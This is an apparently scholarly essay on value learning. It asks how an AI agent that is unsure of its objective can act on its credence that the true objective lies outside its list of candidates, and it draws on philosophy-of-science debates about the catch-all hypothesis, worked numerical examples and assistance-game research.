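# Acting on credence in objectives an agent cannot represent

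## An agent unsure of its objective, and the hypothesis "none of these"

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a machine works out what people want by observing them, instead of pursuing a goal that its designers wrote down in advance. The machine starts with a set of candidate objectives, each a utility function that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. It divides its belief among the candidates and chooses actions by adding up their numbers, weighted by belief. The true objective, the one the machine ought to serve, may not be among the candidates, and a designer can let the machine reserve some belief for that case. But "none of these" assigns no numbers to outcomes, so the machine seems to have no way to use it in choosing. Philosophers and statisticians have argued since at least the early 1960s about a hypothesis of the same form, called the catch-all,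 which concerns scientific theories instead of objectives.

### Expected utility when the objective is in doubt

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, set out the standard theory of choice with a customer-service example. A customer asks an online retailer to refund a defective product, and the retailer can pay at once, refuse, or ask for the product back and inspect it. Those are the acts. How well an act turns out depends on the state of the world: what the item cost, whether it really is broken, whether the customer is telling the truth. An act and a state together fix an outcome, which in this example records the retailer's cash flow and whether the case met the conditions of its returns policy. If p(s) is the probability of state s, x(s) the outcome of act x in that state and u the utility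 function, then the expected utility of x is

EU(x) = Σₛ p(s) · u(x(s))

and the agent picks the act with the highest total. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences over acts satisfy certain postulates chooses as if by this formula.

The formula takes u as known. A value-learning agent has doubts about u as well, so it needs a second layer of probabilities. Let U₁, …, Uₙ be the objectives it can entertain (its hypothesis class), let P(Uᵢ) be its credence, or degree of belief, that Uᵢ is the true one, and let Uᵢ(x) be the expected utility of act x by the lights of Uᵢ, with the uncertainty about the world already averaged out. Then

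EU(x) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ) · Uᵢ(x).

Objectives in the class are representable for this agent, and all others are unrepresentable.

### Learning from what people do

The agent starts with prior credences P(Uᵢ) and updates them as it watches people. To apply Bayes's rule, it needs a model of the person that gives the probability of the observed behaviour under each objective. The usual choice is a "noisily rational" human, who takes an action with probability proportional to exp(β · value of the action). This person acts at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is large.

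Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work through a small case. A person and a robot are building a shape out of blocks, and the robot knows that the target is one of two Tetris shapes. At a certain point the first target requires the person to put a block at the side, while under the second a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. Say the robot gives the first target a credence of 1/4, and the person puts the block at the side. A perfectly rational builder would do so with probability 1 under the first target and 1/2 under the second, so the new credence in the first target is

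(1/4 · 1) / (1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 1/2) = 0.4.

The robot has moved towards the first target but still favours the second. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when the prior is below 1/3, no single move by the person will make such a robot favour the first. To fix this, they propose a robot that treats the person's moves as deliberate hints.

The setting is an assistance game, in which a human and a machine act in a shared environment toward one objective that only the human knows. The idea goes back to work by Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016). Because the machine does well only if the human's actual objective is achieved, it has a reason to watch the human, ask questions, and, in one version called the off-switch game, let the human turn it off.

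All this describes a proposed design, and today's language models are trained differently. Developers train a model on a large body of text, fine-tune it on examples, and then train it towards the answers that human raters prefer, often using a second model that predicts the raters' choices. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that this last step does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about what its user wants. Their alternative is an assistant that helps a player build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. It must consider more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games mostly had about ten or fewer. The agent in these arguments therefore exists in theory and in experiments of this kind, and applying conclusions about it to a chatbot requires further argument.

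### Doubt about which, and doubt about whether any

Bayes's rule rescales the credences to sum to one over the hypothesis class, however badly every member fits the evidence. An agent can therefore strongly favor one hypothesis over the others while having good reason to doubt them all. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who considers two hypotheses about a restaurant kitchen. Either it takes the required precautions and each dish has a 1% chance of carrying Salmonella, or it does not and the chance is 20%. She tests five dishes, and all five come up positive. The probability of that result is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a careless one, so if she began with equal credences, she should now put the careful kitchen at about three in ten million. But she should expect five positives only about once in 3,000 such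 visits even to a careless kitchen, and the result makes her consider a possibility she had not listed, that the test strips were contaminated.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) observe in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that even agents that track uncertainty over objectives treat human behaviour as evidence about which candidate objective is correct, and do not consider whether any of them is. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth lies outside its hypothesis class. A misspecified agent that updates only within its class can become nearly certain of one objective, and its growing confidence gives no indication that the correct objective is missing.

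### The catch-all

An agent can account for the second kind of doubt by adding a catch-all hypothesis to its list. Wenmackers and Romeijn define the catch-all as the complement of all the explicit hypotheses taken together. Applied to objectives, it is the hypothesis that the true objective is not in the agent's hypothesis class. The agent's credence in it is the residual credence, r. Adding the catch-all multiplies the probability of each explicit hypothesis by (1 − r), so the ratios between them stay the same. Whether r can be a definite number is disputed.

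What the catch-all covers depends on the agent and the time. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, it moves from the catch-all to the list, leaving a smaller catch-all. Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for considering a possibility for the first time.

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, credits the name to the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony and his essay *Scientific inference* (1970). Shimony wanted rules for assigning probabilities to scientific hypotheses that would keep a scientist open-minded. His central rule, as he restated it in *Vindication*, a later reply to a critic, was that any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the inquiry. The catch-all extends this open-mindedness to hypotheses nobody has proposed yet. According to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality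 and Objectivity in Science*, Shimony took it seriously because experience shows that science is difficult and frustrating. The theories already proposed should therefore get fairly low priors, which leaves a good deal of probability for the possibility that nobody has yet thought of the right one.

The term "catch-all" is older than Shimony's essay. In a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard's 105th Birthday* (2020) reprints, the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage answered that one can always complete the list "by tacking on a catch-all 'something else'". Barnard still objected, asking what the probability is that a penny lands heads, given "something else". An objective in a value learner's class has to supply a score for each action and, through the model of the person, a probability for each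 piece of human behaviour, but the catch-all as it stands supplies neither.

### Three ways for an objective to be missing

An objective can be missing from the agent's list because nobody included it, even though the agent could state it. The block-building robot considers two target shapes, but a third shape made of the same blocks would be no harder to describe. If the person wants that third shape, adding it to the list is enough to fix the problem.

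The second way is that the objective depends on a feature the agent does not track. In the experiments of Bobu and colleagues, people pushed a robot arm, and a robot with no notion of its distance from the person could mistake a push meant to keep it away from her for a request to move closer to the table. Suppose the agent describes each outcome o by a list of features φ(o), and every objective in its class is a function of φ(o). Two outcomes with the same description then get the same score from every objective in the class. If the person cares about the difference between those two outcomes, her objective is not in the class, and the agent needs a new variable to represent it because reweighting the old features cannot help.

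The agent's language for objectives may also be unable to express what the person wants, even when the agent has the relevant information. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, every goal is a finished arrangement of blocks, and the reward depends on how many placements and removals separate the current structure from that goal. A player might want to lay the roof herself. The assistant can see who lays each block, but her wish is not an arrangement of blocks, so it is not among the 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, and enlarging the grid would not add it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a more radical version, called an ontological crisis, in which an agent finds that its goal assumes the world is made of different things than it really is. A physician instructed to balance a patient's four humours would be in that situation.

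The line between an untracked feature and an inexpressible objective is blurry. If the Minecraft grid also recorded who laid each block, the player's wish would become an ordinary goal. De Canson finds something similar for awareness growth in general. Someone with a wrapped book who has thought only of novels and poems may come to think of short stories (a new item on the list) or of the difference between hardback and paperback (a new dimension for dividing every item). She argues that the apparent difference between such cases disappears under a closer theory. The distinction still helps a designer see what a repair would require. A broad enough prior can cover every objective that the agent's features and language allow, but it can't supply features and concepts the agent lacks. Bobu and colleagues expect the problem to persist even with richer models, since any model will fail to capture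 the motives behind some human actions.

### A missing objective is not a missing fact

An agent can also be ignorant of how the world works, and this needs separate treatment. The retailer's list of states records whether the product is broken and whether the customer is honest, but not whether the courier swapped the parcel. This is a gap in the states over which p ranges. The retailer's utility function can still be right, and once someone describes the missing state, the retailer can score the results. If instead the retailer cares whether honest customers feel accused, but the agent's objectives cover only cash and policy, the gap is in u, and complete knowledge of the courier, the product and the customer would not fill it.

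Demski and Garrabrant argue that gaps in p are unavoidable for any agent that is part of the world it models, because the agent is smaller than its environment and cannot hold an exact model of it. Its hypothesis space therefore does not contain the true universe. The agent can find it hard to tell these gaps from gaps in its class of objectives. A person who shoves a robot arm away from the table may care about something that the robot does not represent, or may have noticed that the table is about to collapse. In either case the shove may look senseless under every objective in the class, but only in the first case is it evidence for the catch-all about objectives.

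### The running example

Suppose an agent manages a system for a person and has three options. It can make a large change to the system (A), make a small change (B), or take the null action (W), which is to do nothing. The agent can represent two objectives, and it divides its non-residual credence equally between them.

| Hypothesis | Credence | A | B | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective 1 | (1 − r)/2 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
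| Objective 2 | (1 − r)/2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Catch-all | r | none given | none given | none given |

The scores already average over what the agent does not know about the world, so only the objective is in doubt. Without the catch-all (r = 0), A scores ½ · 30 + ½ · 10 = 20, B scores 10 and W scores 0, so the agent chooses A.

Learning more about which of the two objectives is right cannot overturn that choice. If the agent gives objective 1 a credence of q and objective 2 a credence of 1 − q, A scores 10 + 20q and B scores 10, so A never scores lower than B. Any reason against the large change must come from the possibility that both objectives are wrong.

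The example assumes that all objectives share a scale, so that ten points under one are worth as much as ten points under another. Savage's theorem does not provide this, since it leaves the zero and the unit of a utility function open. Giving W a score of 0 under both objectives fixes the zero, but a common unit is a further assumption. With only objectives 1 and 2, this assumption does not affect the choice between A and B, because neither objective ranks B above A. It matters once the agent adds an objective that does. Suppose a third objective gives A, B and W scores of −60, 10 and 0, and each objective has a credence of one third. A then averages about −7 and B averages 10, so the agent prefers B. If the third objective is instead stated in units ten times as large, its scores become −6, 1 and 0. It still ranks the actions the same way, but A now averages about 11 and B averages 7, so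 the agent prefers A again. The assumption of a common scale therefore has to cover objectives the agent has not yet thought of, as well as the two on its list.

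## The argument that "none of these" cannot affect a choice

The catch-all row of the table has a credence, r, and no scores. According to the drop-out argument, a row like that can make no difference to what the agent does:

1. The agent ranks actions by expected utility, a sum with one term for each hypothesis about the objective. Each term is the credence in the hypothesis times the utility of the action if the hypothesis is true.
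2. A hypothesis can therefore favour one action over another only through the utilities it specifies.
3. The catch-all specifies no utilities.
4. So the catch-all cannot favour any action, and the agent may rank its actions as if the catch-all were absent.

The size of r does not affect this. An agent that is 99% sure it has misunderstood what the person wants would act exactly like an agent with no such doubt. In the running example, both would make the large change to the system.

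Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the thought informally in *planecrash*, a work of collaborative online fiction that Glowfic Wiki credits to lintamande and Iarwain, Yudkowsky's pen name. Keltham, a visitor to a fantasy world, is teaching the locals how to handle hypotheses. He says that there are infinitely many possible hypotheses and a human brain can hold only a few, so perhaps the ones it has not considered should have almost all of its probability. He then asks of this conclusion, "What advice does it give you for selecting actions?" He says people mostly put no explicit probability on the unconsidered hypotheses and choose using the relative odds of the models they have, though he thinks that badly failing predictions and a general pessimism offer some guidance.

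Keltham has in mind missing facts about the world, not missing objectives, but the drop-out argument has the same shape in both cases.

Steps 1 and 3 are hard to dispute. Step 2 is less secure, because the utility in each term is what the agent expects if the hypothesis is true, and people often have expectations that don't come from the hypothesis. For example, a porter who learns that a crate holds something not on the packing list still expects it to weigh less than a ton.

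### Leaving the term out

Let E(a) be the expected utility of action a over the representable objectives, with their credences rescaled to sum to one. Let C(a) be the expected utility of a given that the catch-all is true. The score of a is then

EU(a) = (1 − r) · E(a) + r · C(a).

In the running example, E is 20 for A, 10 for B and 0 for W. The drop-out argument is about C, for which the agent has no value, and what the argument proves depends on how the agent handles the missing value.

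The agent might delete the term r · C(a) and rescale the remaining credences by dividing them by 1 − r. The score is then E(a), which does not depend on r, so A scores 20 and B scores 10 for any r below 1. Keltham's advice to steer by relative odds has the same effect.

Philosophers of science have defended something similar. As de Canson recounts, Shimony held that each investigation marks out its own "local" universe of discourse and that probabilities are calculated only within it, while Salmon concluded that the catch-all is not a genuine hypothesis and that nobody needs to calculate its probability. Leaving out the catch-all does little harm to a scientist comparing two theories, since the ratio of their probabilities is the same with or without it. But someone choosing an action also needs to know how it would turn out, including if both theories are wrong.

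Deleting the term also implies a fairly specific assumption about an objective the agent cannot describe. If C(a) = E(a), the formula again gives E(a). An agent that deletes the term and rescales therefore behaves exactly as if the unknown objective scored every action, on average, just as the known ones do, with 20 for the large change and 10 for the small one.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr argues in *Epistemic Expansions* (2015) that it is at least sometimes irrational to lose the ability to consider a proposition. She reasons partly that one should not change a credence without new evidence, and that ceasing to have any credence in a proposition is one way of changing it. An agent that strikes the catch-all from its list does something close to this. At r = 0.99, its confidence that one of its own objectives is right jumps from 1% to 100% without new evidence. A defender can answer that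 the agent keeps its doubt and only sets it aside when it chooses, but then the agent needs a reason to choose on the basis of a belief it does not hold.

### The same number for every action

A second way to fill the gap is to give every action the same constant expected utility, k, under the catch-all. Unlike deletion, this leaves r in the formula.

| r | A | B | W | A's lead over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
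| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 + 0.5k | 5 + 0.5k | 0.5k | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 + 0.99k | 0.1 + 0.99k | 0.99k | 0.1 |

A's lead shrinks as the doubt grows, but an agent that maximises expected utility picks the highest score however narrow the margin. It chooses A at r = 0.99 just as it does at r = 0, and the three actions tie only when r reaches 1. The value of k doesn't affect the choice, because k adds the same amount to every action's score. If k is minus a million, the agent expects a catastrophe whatever it does, so it still makes the large change. Deleting the term without rescaling is the same as setting k = 0.

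This version makes the drop-out argument valid by adding a premise. The table gives W a score of 0 under every objective. If the same convention covers unknown objectives, C(W) is 0, so k must be 0 too. The premise then amounts to the claim that neither the large change nor the small one is, on average, better or worse than leaving the system alone for whatever the person wants that the agent cannot represent. Step 3 of the argument does not support that claim, because the agent can have no idea which action the unknown objective favours even if it does favour one.

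### A term with no value

If C(a) is not a number, then r · C(a) is undefined, and so are the total scores for A, B and W. The size of r also makes no difference here, as long as it is above zero. An agent with r = 0 picks A, but the same agent with a residual credence of one in a billion has no ranking of its options.

Philosophers usually call this paralysis, which implies that the agent would stay put, but nothing in the calculation favours W. What a real program would do depends on its code. In standard computer arithmetic, adding anything to NaN ("not a number") gives NaN, and testing whether one NaN is greater than another always returns false. A program that starts with the first option on its list and switches to a later one only if it scores higher will therefore keep the first option, which in the example is A, the large change.

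Carr describes the human version of the problem, which she takes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Someone who has never had a child, tasted an oyster or been to war cannot even entertain the possibilities for what these experiences are like. If a person's credences do not cover some possible outcomes of an action, the action's expected utility is undefined, and it is hard to see what could make the choice rational. Carr stresses that the person lacks the concepts needed to consider these outcomes, which is different from ordinary uncertainty about which outcome will occur. This does not show that the person reasons badly, because good reasoning cannot supply an experience they have not had.

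Carr distinguishes her version from Paul's in a footnote, and the value learner is closer to Paul's. On Paul's view, a person can entertain the outcome in which she has a child but cannot assign it a utility, because she cannot conceive of what it would be like. The agent in the running example can likewise describe what the large change would do to the system, and it can also entertain the catch-all. Carr assumes that an ideally rational agent can negate and conjoin any propositions it can consider. By that standard, an agent that can consider objectives 1 and 2 can also consider "neither". It has a credence in the catch-all as a whole but cannot represent the particular objectives the catch-all covers.

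One reply to the threat of paralysis is that preferences come first, as in Savage's theorem, and credences and utilities only summarise them. Carr reports a traditional view of this kind, which treats credences and utilities as abstractions from a person's dispositions to choose. If the person would make some choice in every situation she could meet, these numbers are never missing. Carr doubts that people have such dispositions towards things they cannot yet conceive of; they may only be disposed to acquire them once they have the concepts. The reply is weaker still for a machine. If a designer builds an agent to calculate scores and act on the highest, its choices depend on the numbers, so when one is missing the agent has no underlying preference from which to recover it.

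### Does nihilism infect everything?

The same problem arises in moral philosophy, in work on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. A leading proposal is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which is the value learner's sum with moral theories in place of objectives and an option's choice-worthiness in place of its utility. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2019) defend the rule for theories that assign quantities to options, where those quantities can be compared across theories. Without these conditions, they say, expected choice-worthiness is undefined and the rule does not apply. Other work by MacAskill covers theories that only rank options, treating them like voters, but the catch-all does not provide a ranking.

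Nihilism is the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. If this means that all options are equal in value, nihilism adds the same constant to each option's expected value, and a person can give it a large credence without changing what she ought to do. But a nihilist may instead hold that options have no value at all, not even equal value. Someone who is 99% sure of a theory on which saving a stranger's life is worth 100 points, and 1% sure of this second kind of nihilism, has to add 99 to 0.01 times a number that does not exist, so the entire sum is undefined.

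Jacob Ross argued that a rational person may assume that nihilism is false when deciding what to do. In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, MacAskill (2013) replies that the principle behind this permission conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to cyclic preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He concludes that nihilism, and any theory on which options are incomparable, seriously threatens the project of handling moral uncertainty by expected value. Chapter 6 of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), his book with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, includes part of the article.

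Even if Ross's permission to ignore nihilism survives MacAskill's criticism, it does not extend to the catch-all. Ignoring nihilism is attractive because, if nihilism is true, nobody loses anything by ignoring it. But if the catch-all is true, the person wants something that the agent can damage.

The threat of infection is also weaker for the catch-all than for nihilism. If the bleaker form of nihilism is true, there are no values to put into the sum, whereas if the catch-all is true, the large change has a definite score under the true objective that is unknown to the agent. The agent may lack an expectation for that score, but people often form expectations about unknown quantities. The fact that the catch-all does not specify utilities does not settle whether the agent can form a reasonable expectation here.

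However, an average can fail to exist even when every number that goes into it exists. In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses the same amount when n is even. The probability that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value would be 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, the series approaches about 0.69, but reordering the terms can make it approach any total. Nothing about the game makes one order the right one, so it has no expected value.

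In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution of this troublesome kind over the value of humanity's future. If so, moral views that are impartial, add up value and weigh risks by expected value alone imply that no real-world option is ever better than any other. Wilkinson considers this absurd, and therefore a reason to think that such views are mistaken somewhere.

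A similar reductio applies to the undefined reading of the catch-all. Almost any sensible agent gives some credence to having missed something about what matters. If that alone left every score undefined, almost no sensible agent would have reason to prefer one action to another, and a surgeon would have no reason to wash her hands. The Pasadena difficulty can still arise for an agent that spreads its residual credence over infinitely many unknown objectives whose scores grow without limit. If all scores lie between fixed bounds on a common scale, the average exists and the difficulty does not arise.

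### When the catch-all drops out

Choosing between two actions requires only the difference between their scores:

EU(a) − EU(b) = (1 − r) · [E(a) − E(b)] + r · [C(a) − C(b)].

When r is above zero, the catch-all contributes nothing to the comparison between a and b if and only if C(a) = C(b). It contributes nothing to the choice as a whole if and only if its expected value is the same for every available action.

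Dropping out in this sense requires more than leaving the order of the actions unchanged. If C(A) is 25 and C(B) is 10, A stays ahead, but the catch-all widens its lead. Deleting the catch-all and rescaling the remaining credences also widens A's lead, because it is equivalent to C favouring A by 10. For any two actions a and b, if C favours b by any amount, some possible scores on the known objectives put a slightly ahead without the catch-all and behind with it. So the catch-all is certain to preserve the order, whatever the known scores are, only when C is constant.

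The condition can also hold when C(A) and C(B) do not exist separately. Suppose much of the unknown objective's score depends on distant events that neither change affects, and this part of the score has no average. For each possible unknown objective, this part is the same under A and B, so it cancels when the agent subtracts one score from the other. The agent can then average the differences.

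In the example, A leads B by 10 on the known objectives. The agent switches to B when C(B) − C(A) is greater than 10(1 − r)/r.

| Residual credence r | Advantage of B under the catch-all needed to overturn A |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | more than 990 |
| 0.1 | more than 90 |
| 0.5 | more than 10 |
| 0.9 | more than about 1.1 |
| 0.99 | more than about 0.1 |

At r = 0.01, following the drop-out argument is roughly right even if the argument's premise is false, unless the stakes under the unknown objective are enormous. At r = 0.99, an agent who follows it chooses A because of a lead of 0.1, which an advantage of about 0.1 for B would cancel. The argument depends most on C being exactly constant when r is high, which is also when it looks most striking.

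### The appeal to symmetry

Someone who wants to keep the argument therefore needs a reason to think that C does not differ between actions. The usual reason is symmetry. For every unknown objective that favours A over B by some amount, swapping the two scores gives another that favours B over A by the same amount. If the agent knows nothing about unknown objectives, it has no reason to believe one member of such a pair more than the other, so the pairs cancel and C(A) equals C(B). Critics of Pascal's wager argue similarly when they match a god who rewards belief with a god who punishes it.

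Every possible objective has a mirror image, but the argument also requires the agent to give both equal credence, which is a much stronger claim. One could try to support it by appeal to simplicity. If an agent weights objectives by how briefly it can state them, an objective and its reverse get almost the same weight, because putting a minus sign in front of a formula barely lengthens it. Even then, symmetry doesn't guarantee that the average exists. The Cauchy distribution, for example, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is symmetric about its centre but has no mean.

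The agent's own list causes a less obvious problem. Objective 1 scores A at 30 and B at 10. Its mirror image, which scores A at 10 and B at 30, is not on the list, so it belongs to the catch-all. If the agent's ignorance were symmetric over all possible objectives, listed and unlisted, the listed ones could favour A only if the unlisted ones favoured B by enough to cancel A's lead, leaving the agent indifferent between A and B. At r = 0.5, the unlisted ones would have to favour B by 10. To get the drop-out conclusion, the defender needs symmetry among the unlisted objectives and a lean towards A among the listed ones.

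What the agent learns by watching the person usually bears on her unlisted wishes as well as on the listed objectives. If she has welcomed every large change so far, that is some reason to think her unlisted wishes tolerate large changes too, and if she has complained each time something moved, that is some reason to think the opposite. This weakens the natural reply that the listed objectives lean towards A because of what the agent has learned, while symmetry describes only what lies beyond the evidence. For C to stay exactly constant, her behaviour would have to be relevant to objectives 1 and 2 but irrelevant to every similar objective that isn't listed.

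What people want is not symmetric either. One wish in the experiments of Bobu and colleagues is that the robot arm keep its distance. The opposite wish, to have the arm as close to one's body as possible, takes no more words to state, but hardly anyone has it. Human wishes come from having bodies that injure easily and lives already arranged around the things people depend on. A prior that weights objectives by the length of their statement does not account for this.

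A small imbalance can change the agent's choice. Suppose that 60% of the agent's residual credence goes to objectives that favour B over A by 50 points, and 40% to objectives that favour A by the same margin. C then favours B by 10, and the agent switches to B once r passes 0.5. An equal split of credence does not guarantee balance, because the margins can differ. If half of the residual credence goes to objectives that favour A by 10 and half to objectives that favour B by 40, C favours B by 15, and the agent switches once r passes 0.4.

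These numbers all favour the small change, but the failure of symmetry does not by itself show that the true numbers would too. A large change is more likely to disturb something the person values and the agent cannot see. But it may also save a system that is failing in a way the agent's objectives do not capture, and then B would be the mistake. To tell which change C favours, and by how much, the agent needs some grounds for expectations about an objective it cannot state.

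## Whether the unknown objective can be given a probability and a utility

To take the catch-all into account in a choice, the agent needs a residual credence r and, for each action a, the expected utility C(a) of a if the catch-all is true. Philosophers of science have argued mostly about r, because scientists don't need C to compare theories. Economists have a model that gives the unknown both a probability and a utility, but the unknown in their model is an outcome, not an objective.

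### Whether anything grounds the probability

Several philosophers hold that nothing could justify a particular value of r. Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. Richard Bradley asks on what basis anyone could choose a probability for prospects about which we know nothing, and Henderson and colleagues see no principled way to do it. De Canson collects these remarks and reconstructs the reasoning behind them, which I will give in her terms as the defectiveness argument:

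1. A catch-all is unintelligible, in that the person who entertains it does not know its content.
2. Nobody can work out how the evidence bears on an unintelligible proposition, so it is intractable: there is no principled way to give it a probability.
3. A theory of rational belief should not rely on intractable propositions.
4. So it should not rely on catch-alls.

The usual illustration is a physicist at the end of the nineteenth century. She could prefer one classical theory to another because it fitted the evidence better, but she had no similar basis for judging whether the true theory was one that nobody had formulated.

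De Canson mainly disputes step 2. Suppose the person with the wrapped book knows that the friend who gave it loves experimental literature. She has good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, even if she has no idea what else it might be. A physicist who knows how many successful theories her predecessors had to abandon has a similar reason to expect that the current ones are wrong. In both cases the person knows something about the catch-all without knowing its content, and what she knows bears on its probability.

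The other steps have problems too. Unintelligibility does not set catch-alls apart, because a layperson told that the candidates in fundamental physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands them no better than "something else". Ordinary hypotheses can also be intractable. If the friend has never mentioned novels or poems, it may be harder to judge the odds between those two than the odds that the book is neither. A ban on intractable propositions would therefore exclude much of what Bayesians want to model.

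De Canson also argues that an orthodox Bayesian must include the catch-all. Orthodox Bayesians assume, as Carr does, that an agent who can consider objectives 1 and 2 can also consider "neither". This assumption applies whether or not the agent expects to think of a third objective.

Her reply defeats the claim that nothing can ground r, but it doesn't supply a value. Whoever builds the agent still has to find evidence that bears on the agent's particular list. A track record is the obvious evidence, and statisticians have a rule for one such case. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) describes it as De Morgan's rule. If someone has made N observations and found t species, the probability that the next observation belongs to a new species is 1/(N + t + 1). Using this rule, an agent that had served 17 people and found two objectives among them would set r at 1/20.

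The difficulty is in counting the objectives. An agent has to infer them from behaviour, whereas a naturalist can usually see that a beetle is unlike the others in the tray. An agent that considers only two objectives will classify a person with a third as having one of those two, so its count would stay at two. Designers who interview the people afterwards could count more accurately.

### The missing likelihood

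The agent also has to revise r as it watches the person. Suppose that r is 0.1 and that she undoes a small trial version of the large change. The agent's model of her gives this behaviour a probability of 0.02 under objective 1 and the same under objective 2. If x is its probability given the catch-all, Bayes's rule gives

new r = 0.1x / (0.1x + 0.9 · 0.02).

| Probability of the behaviour given the catch-all (x) | New residual credence |
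| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | about 0.006 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | about 0.74 |

The same behaviour can nearly rule out the catch-all or make it the most probable hypothesis, depending on x. If x has no value, neither does the new r. The credences in the listed objectives then have no value either, because the formula has the same denominator for every hypothesis. The agent can still compute the ratio between its credences in objectives 1 and 2, because the denominator cancels, but it can't compute either credence on its own.

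A listed objective gets its likelihood from the model of the noisily rational human, which takes as input how much each action is worth to her. The catch-all covers many objectives, so its likelihood is an average of theirs, weighted by how probable each one is if the catch-all is true. An agent that can't represent those objectives has neither the likelihoods nor the weights. The definition of a catch-all doesn't narrow down its likelihood either. Wenmackers and Romeijn define theirs as the set of all probability functions over the possible data that no explicit hypothesis includes. For almost any data, this set contains some functions that make the data nearly certain and others that make them nearly impossible.

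### Leaving the credence open

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose assigning no values to the prior and likelihood of the catch-all hypothesis, an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. In the "vocal" version, the prior τ, which is strictly between 0 and 1, and the likelihood x remain as symbols in every formula. In the "silent" version, the catch-all has no prior or likelihood, and every probability is conditional on the truth being among the explicit hypotheses.

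They recommend staying silent until a new hypothesis turns up, then becoming vocal long enough to add it. When their food inspector suspects that her test strips are contaminated, she takes part of τ as the prior for that hypothesis, as if she had held it all along, and then updates on the old results. Contaminated strips would have made five positives certain, so with equal priors the new hypothesis is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen. Because τ has no definite value, successive discoveries also can't use up the probability set aside for them, as the philosopher of science John Earman had worried they might.

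The drawback, which they openly accept, is that the inspector's beliefs are all conditional on the truth being on her list. A silent agent in the running example would therefore choose exactly as if it had deleted the catch-all. A vocal agent can't tell whether A leads B, because the lead depends on τ and on the difference in C, and neither has a value. Replacing the bare symbol with an interval of values would be a different proposal that goes further.

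Adjusting r with a rule of thumb does not avoid the need to choose x. Suppose the designers tell the agent to raise r from 0.1 to 0.5 whenever the person undoes a trial change. The table above shows that, if the agent's beliefs are to be coherent, this rule sets x at 0.18, which means that people with unlisted objectives are nine times as likely to undo the trial as people with listed ones. So the designers have adopted a prior over what the unknown objectives predict, whether or not they wrote it down.

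The probabilities of all the things the person might do must sum to one under the catch-all, and also under the listed objectives taken together. If the catch-all makes it more likely that she undoes the trial, it must make some other response less likely. An agent that raises r when she undoes the trial must therefore lower it, at least slightly, for some other response. A rule that can only raise r does not correspond to any prior. I think this result is useful to the designers because it replaces a vague worry about unknown objectives with a claim about people that they could check.

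### A catch-all for an agent that expects to learn more

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson raise a different objection to the catch-all. If it means everything beyond the agent's explicit list, the agent would need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those it can't articulate, and they doubt any agent has this. They prefer a "subjective catch-all", which stands for possibilities the agent can't specify but thinks it may have left out. Only agents who suspect their list is incomplete have one.

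This conflicts with de Canson's view that "neither" comes with objectives 1 and 2 as a matter of logic. For a value learner, the practical difference is which evidence would be relevant. "Some utility function other than these two" covers so much that it is hard to know where to start looking for evidence. "She cares about something in how the system is arranged that I have not listed" is narrower, and the person's past complaints about rearrangements are directly relevant to it.

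Steele and Stefánsson also propose a constraint on how probable the subjective catch-all should be, which they call Awareness Reflection. When the only thing that will change is that an agent becomes aware of more possibilities, its present credence should equal the average of the credences it expects to have afterwards. Suppose that someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives sunshine a credence of 0.4, cloud 0.4, and some kind of weather she has not thought of 0.2. If she expects that thinking of it would on average leave her more than 20% confident that the day will be neither sunny nor cloudy, her confidence should already be above 20%. An agent that violates the principle is open to a series of bets that are sure to lose it money.

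An agent that thinks further reflection is equally likely to leave r at 0.1 or raise it to 0.5 should therefore set r at 0.3 today. The principle does not apply if the agent expects that reflection to distort its judgment. Applying it also requires a forecast of the agent's later credences, most plausibly based on what happened when the agent's list grew before.

Even if an agent expects no change on average, a discovery can bring a large one. Karni and Vierø point out that mapping new regions of the Earth left less of it to discover, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had known to ask. In their theory, the probability of further surprises can fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery. An agent that learns of one unlisted wish might likewise conclude that its list is now nearly complete, or that its way of making lists is poor.

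### A model with a utility for the unknown

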